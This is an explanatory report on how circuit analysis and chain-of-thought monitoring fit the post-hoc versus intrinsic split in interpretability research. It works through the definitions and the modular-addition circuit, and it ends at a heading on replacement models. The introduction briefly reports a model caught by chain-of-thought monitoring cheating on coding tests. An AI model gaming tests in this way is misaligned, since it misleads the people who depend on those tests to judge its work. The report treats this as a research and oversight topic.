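# Are Circuit Analysis and Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Post-Hoc or Intrinsic Interpretability?

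## What do "post-hoc" and "intrinsic" mean, and what do they test for?

Interpretability research tries to make the behaviour of trained machine learning models understandable to people. Researchers commonly sort its methods into two kinds, intrinsic and post-hoc. A model is intrinsically interpretable if its builders designed it so that people can understand it directly. Some authors call this inherent, ante-hoc or "by design" interpretability. A post-hoc explanation is one made for an existing model that was not designed to be explained. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) still treats the two as contrasting paradigms, and its appendix compares definitions from thirteen earlier works.

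Researchers developed much of this vocabulary for models that sort patients by risk or photographs by content. Two techniques now used on large language models became common only later. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse engineer a trained network by breaking its internal computation into parts and causal steps that a person can follow. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another model reads the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, and looks for errors or unwanted behaviour without examining the model's internals. MIT Technology Review (2026) presented both as new approaches and reported that OpenAI had used monitoring to catch one of its models cheating on coding tests.

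Neither circuit analysis nor chain-of-thought monitoring fits clearly into the older division between post-hoc and intrinsic interpretability. Circuit analysis starts with a network that has already been trained and wasn't designed to be interpretable, but it aims to find the mechanism itself. A model writes its chain of thought after training but before it gives its answer. Researchers disagree about how to classify both techniques, partly because they define the labels by different criteria.

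### Some terms for what goes on in a language model

A language model takes text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It produces an answer one token at a time, adding each token it picks to the text and running again on the longer text. What it computes depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network calculates from a particular input. Molnar notes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter in the third edition of his textbook, that a single prediction by a neural network can take millions of multiplications, so a person can't follow the whole calculation by hand.

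Someone who has a deep network's weights can print every one of them and still not understand the network. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) uses this case to distinguish being open to inspection from being understandable, two ideas that the word "transparent" tends to merge. A deep network whose weights are open to inspection may count as transparent and still be "not remotely understandable".

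In older work, "feature" means an input variable, such as a patient's age. In work on the insides of networks, it means a property of the input that some pattern of activations represents, such as a passage being in French. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out an identifiable piece of computation. To check that a component does what they think it does, researchers intervene on it by switching it off or overwriting its activation with a value from another input, and see whether the output changes. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) surveyed techniques for looking inside deep networks under the name "inner" interpretability.

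A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its final answer and then reads as input while producing that answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write such text at length. A monitor is a person or a second model that reads the chain of thought to look for problems.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, which is a stricter requirement than agreement with the output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Both variables correlate with race in the data, so a second model that predicts from race could match the first one's outputs fairly well. The second model's explanation would be that a person will probably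 be arrested because they are black, which is false because the first model never uses race. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) argues that convincing but false explanations can lead people to trust a model without good reason, and criticizes researchers in both older camps, intrinsic and post-hoc, for taking faithfulness for granted.

### The definitions, side by side

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers called their models interpretable even though the term had no agreed technical meaning. He focused mainly on supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, and sorted the proposals he found under two questions: "How does the model work?" (transparency) and "What else can the model tell me?" (post-hoc interpretation).

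Lipton splits transparency by level. A whole model is transparent if it has simulatability, meaning that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. Its parts are transparent if it has decomposability, meaning that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, one node of a decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Decomposability requires inputs that are meaningful on their own, but a weight's meaning can still depend on which other inputs the model includes. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk in a linear model can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. Training a linear model provably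 converges to a unique solution, whereas nobody can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem. Lipton notes that humans have none of these forms of transparency.

Humans have post-hoc interpretability. People justify their decisions in words, and the process behind the justification may be distinct from the process behind the decision. Lipton uses this as the model for post-hoc interpretation, in which he includes text explanations, visualisations of what a network has learned, local explanations of single predictions, and explanation by example. In his first example of a text explanation, one model learns to choose actions in a game, and a second is trained to turn the first one's internal state into an account of strategy that resembles those given by human players. Such an account can be plausible without describing how the first model chose. Lipton sees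 an advantage in post-hoc methods because they work on opaque models without reducing predictive performance. He also warns that someone could optimise them, deliberately or not, to produce explanations that placate people. He compares this to college admissions, where talk of leadership or originality has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

He wrote that the division is "not absolute", because some post-hoc techniques are meant to uncover what particular parameters do, and he classed understanding parameters as an aim of transparency.

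Rudin draws a similar distinction and argues that decisions about parole or medical treatment should use only interpretable models. An interpretable model, she says, is usually "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or obeys known structure in its domain. For example, the builder may require that predicted risk can only rise with some variable, or may allow only a handful of variables. She denies that any all-purpose definition exists and describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones. She contrasts interpretable models with explainable machine learning, in which a researcher builds "a second (posthoc) model" to explain a black box, meaning a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or that its owner keeps secret. She prefers interpretable models because they provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what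 they compute. A second model can be wrong about the first, and she argues that a perfectly faithful one would simply equal the original. Because she uses "post-hoc" as a criticism, researchers have a practical reason to care whether the term applies to their method.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish model-based from post hoc interpretability by the stage of work at which each happens. Model-based interpretability belongs to the modelling stage, where the practitioner constrains the form of the model so that it readily gives insight into what it has learned. Post hoc interpretability belongs to the next stage, where methods extract information from a trained model without changing it, so they cannot affect its accuracy on its task. They can change only what Murdoch and colleagues call descriptive accuracy, the degree to which an interpretation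 "objectively captures the relationships learned" by the model. Murdoch and colleagues think model-based constraints may reduce accuracy on the task, though Rudin calls the supposed necessity of that trade-off a myth.

Molnar's textbook has drawn the distinction in two ways. In an earlier edition, *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* calls interpretability intrinsic if it comes from restricting a model's complexity, as with short decision trees, and post hoc if it comes from applying methods after training. In the third edition, *Methods Overview* uses the term "interpretability by design" and makes it depend on the training algorithm, which must search only among models that people can interpret. Molnar pictures interpretation as a layer on top of the model when a method ignores the model's internals, and as merged with the model layer when the model is interpretable by design.

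### A list of rules and a map of pixels

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. One simple kind is a list of if-then rules, where each case moves down the list until a rule applies. Murdoch and colleagues reproduce an example from medicine. Its makers used data on 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, to predict who would have a stroke within a year, and their learning method produces only lists of rules. The resulting list has seven lines. A patient over 60 with hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) gets a risk of 58.9%. Anyone else with a cerebrovascular disorder gets 47.8%, and anyone still left who has had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain, gets 23.8%. Two more lines cover a narrowed carotid artery and altered consciousness in patients over 60. The remaining patients get 4.6% if they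 are 70 or younger and 8.7% if they are older. A nurse can work through this model in her head, and if a patient of 75 with none of the listed conditions asks why her risk is 8.7%, the nurse can read out the steps that led to it.

A network that classifies photographs has no lines to read out, so researchers often compute a saliency map. As Lipton describes it, they calculate the gradient of the network's output for the correct class with respect to the input. This gives, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. They then lay these numbers over the photograph as a mask, so that the influential regions stand out. The gradient provides a linear approximation of the score around one image. If s(x) is the network's score for image x, g is the gradient at x and d is a small change to the pixels, then s(x + d) is roughly s(x) + g·d. The approximation holds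 close to x and may fail a short way off. Lipton cautions that the map may look very different after a change to a single pixel.

Rudin's stronger complaint is that the map shows which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. Her example is a photograph of a dog with two maps, one showing the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The two maps look essentially the same. Rudin adds that researchers who publish only the map for the correct label hide this weakness from their readers.

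### Four tests behind two labels

The definitions above mix four separate questions. The grouping and names are this report's own. Each of the works cited relies on some of these questions, but none lists them.

| Test | What decides it | The stroke rules | The saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Whether the explanation comes into being after training, or after the answer | Neither: training itself produces the rules | Both: someone computes it on a finished network, for an output already given |
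| Design | Whether anybody constrained or trained the model in order to make it understandable | Yes: the learning method can only produce rule lists | No: the network's builders aimed at accurate labels |
| Identity | Whether the explanation is part of the model's own computation or a separate object that approximates it | Part of it: the model runs on these rules | Separate: the network never uses the map |
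| Content | Whether the explanation tells how the model works or gives other useful information | How it works | Where the output is sensitive |

In every row, the rules are intrinsic and the map is post-hoc. The map is post-hoc on the identity test because it is a picture of the network's local behaviour and plays no part in producing the label. This verdict is perhaps the least clear-cut, since the gradient comes straight from the network's own weights and no second model is involved. With examples like these, an author could define the two terms by any of the four tests and sort the methods the same way, which partly explains why the split looked simple.

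Different authors use different tests. Lipton's two questions are the content test almost word for word. Rudin uses design to define the interpretable side and identity to define the other, and treats faithful content as the benefit of choosing an interpretable model. Murdoch and colleagues use design for one side and timing for the other, as does Molnar's earlier edition. In these mixed definitions, "intrinsic" describes what somebody did to the model and "post-hoc" describes how or when somebody got the explanation, so the labels are not opposites. Molnar observes that post-hoc methods also work on intrinsically interpretable models. For example, one can shuffle the values of a single input variable and measure how much a decision tree's error grows, which is a post-hoc analysis of an intrinsic model.

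Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, found the same problem within the intrinsic label alone, which they call "ante-hoc". They list several things people mean by it: a model that explains itself, a model that is inherently interpretable, an explanation and a prediction that come from the same model, and a model that constitutes its own explanation in whole or in part. They argue that many of these do not fit Rudin's definition by constrained form. They distinguish ante-hoc from post-hoc by where the explanatory information comes from. It is endogenous if it is extracted directly from a transparent model and keeps to that model's own variables, and exogenous if it comes from a separate explanatory model or a different representation of the data. This is close to the identity test, and it makes timing irrelevant, because an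 independent algorithm can retrieve endogenous information long after training and the result is still guaranteed to be true of the model.

### Methods on which the tests already disagree

Nobody needs a language model to find cases where the four tests give different verdicts. Molnar supplies a neat one at the end of *Methods Overview*, in a passage on how blurred the lines are. A linear regression predicts by adding up terms, each of which is a coefficient b multiplied by the value x of some variable. To explain one prediction, an analyst can list those products, and from each subtract the average that the same product takes across the data. The contribution of variable j is then

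b_j·x_j − average(b_j·x_j).

These figures are Shapley values, which divide a prediction fairly among the variables. Textbooks normally treat them as a post-hoc method that works on any model. The explanation is post-hoc by timing, because the analyst worked it out after training and for a given prediction. The model is intrinsic by design. The explanation is also intrinsic, or very nearly so, by identity and content, because each figure is a term that the model actually adds, shifted by a constant.

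Sokol and Vogt offer a similar case with a decision tree that has grown too large to take in. An algorithm can find two neighbouring leaves with different outcomes and report what would have to change for a person to move from one to the other. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "with a slightly higher income you would have got the loan". It is produced after training and covers only a small part of the model, but it is exactly true of the tree. Sokol and Vogt conclude that post-hoc insights can, under the right conditions, be as faithful as ante-hoc ones. Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanation does not obviously apply here, since she objects to second models that imitate the first.

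Large decision trees are also a problem for the intrinsic label. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable as classes, because a deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A tree that large passes the design test, but nobody can simulate all of it. A person may still be able to check one prediction, because the path from the root to a single leaf is much shorter than the tree, and Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes for this reason. People can also misread a small tree even when they can see all of it. Sokol and Vogt cite an experiment by Bell and colleagues in which people looked at a picture of a decision tree and had to name the most important variable. They tended to pick the one at the root, which is not necessarily the most important.

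The clearest example is in Lipton's own list. Under text explanations, he describes a system by McAuley and Leskovec that predicts how a customer will rate a product. They trained the rating model alternately with a model of the topics in written reviews, and linked the two so that the hidden factors behind the ratings would also account for what reviewers wrote about. They then explained a recommendation by showing the top words of the matching topics. The system looks intrinsic on the design test, because they shaped the rating model so that its factors would correspond to readable topics. It also looks partly intrinsic on the timing test, because training produced much of the material for the explanation along with the model. Lipton nevertheless lists the system as post-hoc, and remarks that reading a topic by its top words is itself a post-hoc technique. His classification is consistent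 only because his criterion is content. Under Murdoch's definition, the same system would have to be classified as intrinsic.

The intrinsic label sometimes fits only one stage of a model's computation. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) call a method intrinsic when the model's architecture helps to provide the explanation. They discuss networks that answer questions about a paragraph by first writing a small program, such as "find the relevant items, filter them, take the largest number". The program is readable by construction, but how the network arrived at it may not be interpretable. They therefore object to calling such systems "white-box" models, since often only part of the model is transparent. They also quote Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that a method's being inherently interpretable "is merely a claim that needs to be verified". Their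 example is attention, which assigns weights to the words of a network's input. Many researchers took those weights for a built-in explanation of the output, but papers that tested the idea reached contradictory conclusions.

### Søgaard's objection: after what?

Søgaard (2022), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, goes further and calls the distinction "inherently problematic". He reviewed ten published taxonomies and judged every one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Most of them combine the intrinsic/post-hoc distinction with one between local methods, which explain single predictions, and global methods, which describe a model as a whole. Søgaard keeps the local/global distinction but makes it more precise. He defines a method as global if it includes a step that fits new parameters by minimising some objective over the model and a sample of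 data, and as local otherwise. A saliency map is local because it needs only one image and no fitting. A probe is global because it is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to find out whether they carry some property, such as whether a word is a noun.

His main argument is that "after" means different things for local and global methods. A local post-hoc method comes after inference, once the model has produced the output in question, while a global one comes after training and adds a separate training phase of its own. Any taxonomy that uses both the local/global and the post-hoc/intrinsic splits is therefore inconsistent. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar use "post-hoc" in yet another way. They care about accountability when a deployed system has done harm, so they distinguish explaining a model before deployment from being able to explain it retroactively.

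Søgaard also doubts that the distinction is binary. A probe trained during the last epoch (one pass through the training data) of the network's own training is neither part of the original design nor a later addition. TracIn is similarly hard to classify, because it estimates how much particular training examples influenced a prediction by using copies of the model saved at various points during training. Søgaard takes such cases to show that the two categories are really parts of a continuum, and would rather classify methods by the direction in which they run through the network.

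As evidence from practice, he adds that six methods appeared in more than one of the surveys, which classified four of the six differently. This is weaker evidence about "post-hoc" than it might seem, because the comparison pools both splits. One of the four is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's behaviour around one input, and the surveys differ over whether it is local only or both local and global. Speith found comparable disorder in a separate review of eleven papers, which variously classify LIME as a surrogate model, an explanation by simplification and a measure of feature importance. Those disagreements are about finer categories, and the distinction between training an explainable model and explaining a trained one was among the few things that the eleven papers had in common.

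Sokol and Vogt contradict Søgaard, holding that authors generally use "post-hoc" consistently and that only "ante-hoc" is used inconsistently. Both claims can be true if Sokol and Vogt's is about which methods get the label and Søgaard's is about what the label means. For a photograph classifier, every reading of "after" picks out nearly the same methods. The network labels the photograph in a single pass and produces nothing to read between the end of training and the output, so anyone who computes a saliency map does so after both. Authors could therefore agree for years on which methods are post-hoc without noticing that they had different reasons for calling them that.

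The ambiguity is also fairly easy to fix by consistently writing "post-training" or "post-inference", whichever is meant. The probe from the last epoch is harder to classify, at least by the timing test, but the design test may well settle it. If the probe's errors feed back into the network's weights, then the researcher has shaped the network to make that property easy to read, and the result is to some degree built in. If the weights would have been the same without the probe, the analysis is still post-hoc, even though it began before training ended.

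## Is reverse engineering a trained network a post-hoc explanation?

Researchers who look for circuits usually start with a trained network, which makes their work post-hoc by the definition that Murdoch and colleagues use. Several authors accept that label, but others think it gives the wrong idea of what a circuit is. Their disagreement is easier to judge after seeing one circuit in full. A good example comes from a network trained only to add. It is a toy model, a small network that researchers train on a simple task in order to study it.

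### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on addition modulo 113. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Their main network has one layer, and its dimensions imply about 226,000 weights. An embedding turns each input number into a list of 128 numbers. An attention layer and a block of 512 neurons then combine the two inputs. An output stage gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score.

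Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those but kept failing on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get the unseen pairs right too. Researchers call this late improvement "grokking". To find out what had changed inside the network, they worked out the algorithm in the finished version.

The algorithm treats numbers as angles, much as a clock face does when 10 o'clock plus three hours comes to 1 o'clock. For a given frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding represents the number a by the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a point on a circle. The finished network relies on five frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. After the embedding, it has sines and cosines for a and for b separately, and it needs them for the sum. The attention layer and the neurons get there by two identities from school trigonometry:

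cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The output stage uses a third identity to compare the sum with each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c and stored in the weights, so this step only requires weighting and adding. The score of c is a weighted sum of the results for the five frequencies.

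This score is highest at the right remainder. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1, its maximum. Because 113 is prime, no cosine reaches 1 for any other c. One frequency would therefore be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. For 100 + 20, the wave with k = 14 gives the right answer, 7, a score of 1 and the wrong answer 15 a score of 0.998. But the wave with k = 35 gives 15 a score of −0.99. If all five waves counted equally, 7 would total 5 and 15 would total about 1.4.

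Some of the evidence for this account comes from inspecting the network. The matrix from the neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of sines and cosines at the five frequencies, with a remainder under 0.55% of its size. A sum of five waves accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits across all input pairs and candidate answers. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

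A network could contain such patterns without relying on them, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network and measured the effect on the loss. The loss is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability.

- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing all the others together cut the loss by 70%.
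- The five frequencies correspond to ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each. Keeping only those ten halved the loss. Deleting them and keeping everything else raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from guessing at random among 113 answers.
- Overwriting the 433 neurons with their polynomials raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

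The improvements are tiny in absolute terms, since the network's loss was already about 0.00000024. But they show that the network doesn't need whatever the five-wave account leaves out, at least for this task.

### Clock and Pizza

Different networks can learn different algorithms for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm in networks with other depths and other primes, but Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a second one in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, one standard and one with attention held constant. Holding attention constant matters because the algorithm above uses attention to multiply sines by cosines. Both networks learned to place numbers on circles. The standard network then used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, while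 the other network used a different one, which they call the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two input points, which gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to. That takes absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily, and no multiplication of one input by the other. At a single frequency, the score of answer c is

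|cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the Clock's formula with an extra factor in front. The factor shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. On a twelve-hour face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints fall on the centre, where nothing distinguishes a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The network makes up for this by running several circles in parallel. With one circle left in place, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%.

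When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variance in its logits, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. They also found that networks switch sharply between the two algorithms as width and attention strength vary, and that some networks learn neither.

Two networks can therefore learn to do the same sums by different methods. Their answers alone are not enough to tell them apart, but their logits are, because the Pizza network's logit for the right answer depends on how far apart the inputs are.

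Both are early results on toy models. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models use more and bigger circuits. The explanation of the addition network is nearly complete, so the network is a favourable case for the view that circuit analysis is more than post-hoc explanation.

### Where different authors put it

Nanda and colleagues call their approach "post-hoc mechanistic interpretability", without comment. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reviews work on neurons, attention heads and representations, describes this as analysing models "in a post-hoc manner", also without comment, and then turns to how abilities develop during training. The contrast suggests that "post-hoc" here means only "after training".

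In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) define post-hoc analysis as applying external tools to a trained, fixed model, and they include mechanistic tools in this category. They object that these methods depend on "auxiliary approximations rather than the model's native computation". For example, attribution methods such as LIME fit a simple model that approximates the original near a given input. A probe may find information that the network carries but never uses. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few readable features, doesn't reproduce those activations exactly. Gao and colleagues accept that interventions on a model's own components give more faithful results, but they find these results too fine-grained to explain the model's overall behaviour.

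Much of this criticism doesn't apply to the addition network. Interventions on it together give a coherent account of everything it was trained to do, and the directions that matter are the network's own. The objection that the explanation is approximate still partly applies, because the five waves miss 5% of the variance. The way Gao and colleagues separate the two paradigms raises a bigger difficulty. They call a method intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the critical path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. The ten directions in the addition network easily meet this criterion. Gao and colleagues could reply that they mean components a designer put there, and they do describe intrinsic interpretability as transparency built into architecture and training. But then the classification would depend on the designer's intention rather than on a component's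 place in the computation.

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, treat mechanistic interpretability as distinct from both post-hoc and intrinsic interpretability. They say post-hoc methods explain single predictions by approximation or by attributing them to inputs, while mechanistic work recovers the algorithm a network applies to a whole class of problems. They also require mechanistic work to involve intervention, so they count displaying the words an attention head weights most heavily as post-hoc, but disabling the head and measuring the change as mechanistic. This distinction matters because Jain and Wallace had shown that very different attention patterns can lead to identical predictions. Kadem and Zheng acknowledge that intervention can mislead too, because if two heads do the same job, removing either one seems harmless.

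Kadem and Zheng add that their categories are not mutually exclusive, which weakens the claim that mechanistic interpretability is a third kind. If a piece of work can be both mechanistic and post-hoc, calling it mechanistic doesn't show that it isn't post-hoc. Researchers also disagree about what counts as mechanistic. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that probing long predates mechanistic interpretability and that people now often classify it as mechanistic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) denies that a linear probe by itself is a mechanistic explanation.

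Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic explanation more strictly. The explanation must be about the network itself, not the software around it that picks tokens or calls tools. It must be "ontic", meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network. It must also give an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and it must be falsifiable. This definition rests on their view that a network which generalises already contains an explanation of its own behaviour in the structure it has learned, and that researchers can extract it.

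The addition circuit does well by these standards. If the network had kept working without its key frequencies, that would have refuted the account. Realism is probably the hardest condition to meet. A Fourier transform, the mathematical operation that splits data into waves, works on any matrix, so the frequencies could be only a convenient notation. The evidence that the network does contain them is that its embedding has significant weight at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and five of those are the ones the network needs.

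Ayonrinde and Jaburi use their definition to separate mechanistic work from other paradigms, such as explanation by human-chosen concepts. None of their four conditions concerns when someone produced the explanation or why the developers built the model as they did. Their category is therefore independent of the older division between post-hoc and intrinsic interpretability, and an explanation could satisfy all four conditions and still be post-hoc in Murdoch's sense.

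Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, argue that any method of explaining a neural network is post-hoc under Lipton's scheme, because neural networks are inherently opaque, but that the label is inadequate. They read the post-hoc category as a set of techniques for explaining specific outputs, whereas circuit discovery aims to identify the algorithms a network has learned. They compare this change in focus to psychology's move from behaviourism, which linked stimulus to response, to the study of mental processes.

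They also borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the hardware or software that runs the algorithm. The Clock and Pizza networks show why this distinction is useful. Both networks compute the same thing with different algorithms, and the label "post-hoc" doesn't indicate whether an explanation has identified the algorithm.

That complaint is fair, but two steps in the argument for it are open to doubt. Lipton's post-hoc methods already include visualisations of what a network has learned, so his category isn't limited to explanations of single outputs. The argument from necessity also assumes that opacity is permanent. The addition network was opaque until Nanda and colleagues, without changing its weights, explained most of what it does.

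This suggests a fourth reading, based on Lipton's remark that some post-hoc techniques pursue transparency: circuit analysis works after training towards the kind of understanding that a short list of rules gives from the start. We can judge its progress by Lipton's three levels of transparency. At the level of the whole model, nobody can step through 226,000 weights by hand. Someone with a table of cosines could compute the five-wave scores, but they would be simulating the description rather than the network. At the level of parts, 433 neurons have a clear role and 79 fit less well.

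At the level of training, Nanda and colleagues used the circuit to examine earlier versions of the network. They tested how well each version did with only the five frequencies, and how badly it did on the training pairs without them. The circuit formed gradually between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400. Performance on unseen pairs jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, a training pressure towards small weights, removed the memorised answers. They could explain the jump but had no general way to predict when one would happen, so even this very small network is only partly transparent.

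### Would a perfectly faithful explanation equal the model?

Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, which seems to rule out any explanation that is both accurate and worth having. Such an explanation would make the original unnecessary, and any less faithful one is wrong in some cases. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether the case at hand is in the other 10%.

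An explanation could "equal" the addition network in its outputs alone or in every weight. A short program that adds the two numbers and takes the remainder matches the network's outputs perfectly. This program makes the network redundant, as Rudin predicts, but it contains nothing about circles or frequencies, and it would match a Clock network and a Pizza network equally well. Matching outputs is therefore not enough to make an explanation faithful, as Rudin's own example of the race-based imitation model implies. Full equality would require copying every weight, and the copy would be perfectly faithful but exactly as hard to understand as the original.

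Unlike these two, the five-wave account both fits in a few lines and describes how the network reaches its answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain how this is possible by treating explanation as a kind of compression. A table of an idealised pendulum's position over time is long, but an equation and a starting state are enough to regenerate it because the motion is regular. They point out that a zip file is also compressed but doesn't give understanding, so the shorter form has to be one that people can use. They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the model's, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. The one-line program is behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

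Rudin could still object that the short account is false in places, and strictly speaking she would be right. It leaves 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained, and it explains little about the 79 neurons that fit poorly, a sixth frequency that is present in the embedding but hardly used later, or why training settled on these five frequencies. The unexplained variance doesn't mean that the account gets 5% of the sums wrong. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with the five-wave approximation, the loss on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth of its former value. In that sense, the account describes a slightly cleaner network than the real one. It is a reliable explanation of how the network adds, though not of its exact confidence on a given pair.

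Whether the omissions matter depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim from Dmitry Vaintrob that people can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision". An explanation can leave something out without being wrong, as long as its makers know what they left out. Rudin's argument doesn't allow for this because Rudin assumes that an explanation is a replica, which has to produce some output in every case. A statement such as "without frequency 14 the network does much worse" is true even though it doesn't reproduce the network's outputs.

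Rudin's worry about the remaining 10% still applies when nobody can measure what an explanation omits. Researchers can run the addition network on all 12,769 of its inputs, but they can't test a language model on every input. *From Approximation to Emergence* holds that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples, and an explanation that holds on the tested examples may fail on others. If the model advises on parole or medical treatment, such a failure is close to the danger Rudin had in mind.

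Rudin also remarks that if an explanation were completely faithful, the original model would be interpretable. This fits the reading of circuit analysis as a way to seek transparency, because a complete success would show that people could understand the network even though nobody had constrained it to be interpretable. Rudin says only that interpretable models are usually constrained in form, so she could accept such a case, though she might doubt that anyone will produce one at a useful scale.

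### The four tests on a circuit

Suppose researchers read a circuit directly from the weights and activations of an ordinary model, without training a more readable replacement to study.

The explanation is post-hoc in that it comes after training. It doesn't really come after the network's answers, because the account of the addition network covers any sum the network is given later. The circuit itself exists before the explanation does. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually track a circuit's growth by analysing the completed mechanism at the end of training, then going back to measure how much of it was present at earlier stages.

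Reverse engineering the addition network is also post-hoc by the design test, which is whether somebody constrained the model in order to make it understandable. Nobody did that here. Weight decay comes closest to an exception, because the network learned the general method only with it or some similar pressure, and that method happened to be compact enough to decipher. But weight decay is a standard precaution against memorising, and it wasn't used to make the network readable. Models that researchers train to have readable circuits would count as intrinsically interpretable by this test.

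Reverse engineering looks intrinsic when judged by identity, because the ten directions, unlike a saliency map, are part of the network's computation, and the network fails without them. But the written description of the circuit is a separate object. It is a formula, with coefficients that Nanda and colleagues fitted to the logits, that approximates the network. The stroke rules from the medical example don't raise this problem, because that model already consists of sentences a nurse can read. Somebody has to translate the network into a readable form, and the translation may contain errors even though the thing translated is the model itself.

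The content test gives the clearest result, because the account describes how the model works.

The tests split evenly, with timing and design on the post-hoc side and identity and content on the intrinsic side. Much of the published disagreement follows from this split. Zhao and colleagues classify by timing, and Kadem and Zheng by content and method. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) places mechanistic work on a spectrum between intrinsically interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. That is a reasonable summary, but it could suggest that a circuit is halfway between the two on a single scale, when it is clearly found after training, was not designed, and describes mechanism.

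The claim by Gao and colleagues about auxiliary approximations is different because it concerns what the tools do, which can vary between tools. It applies only weakly to a circuit that researchers read from a network's own weights and tested by deleting its parts. It applies much more strongly when researchers first train a sparse autoencoder and then describe the model in terms of that second network's features.

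## Does a circuit describe the model itself or a substitute for it?

Nanda and colleagues could interpret the addition network through its own neurons because most of them had a single function. In a large language model, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls such neurons polysemantic and describes them as a major obstacle to reverse engineering. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts. Analyzing larger units, such as whole attention heads, doesn't solve the problem because each one performs many unrelated functions on different texts.

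Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained a second network with more readable units, traced circuits in it, and then checked their findings in the original model. Whether the circuits describe the original model depends on how closely the two networks correspond.

### Building the replacement model

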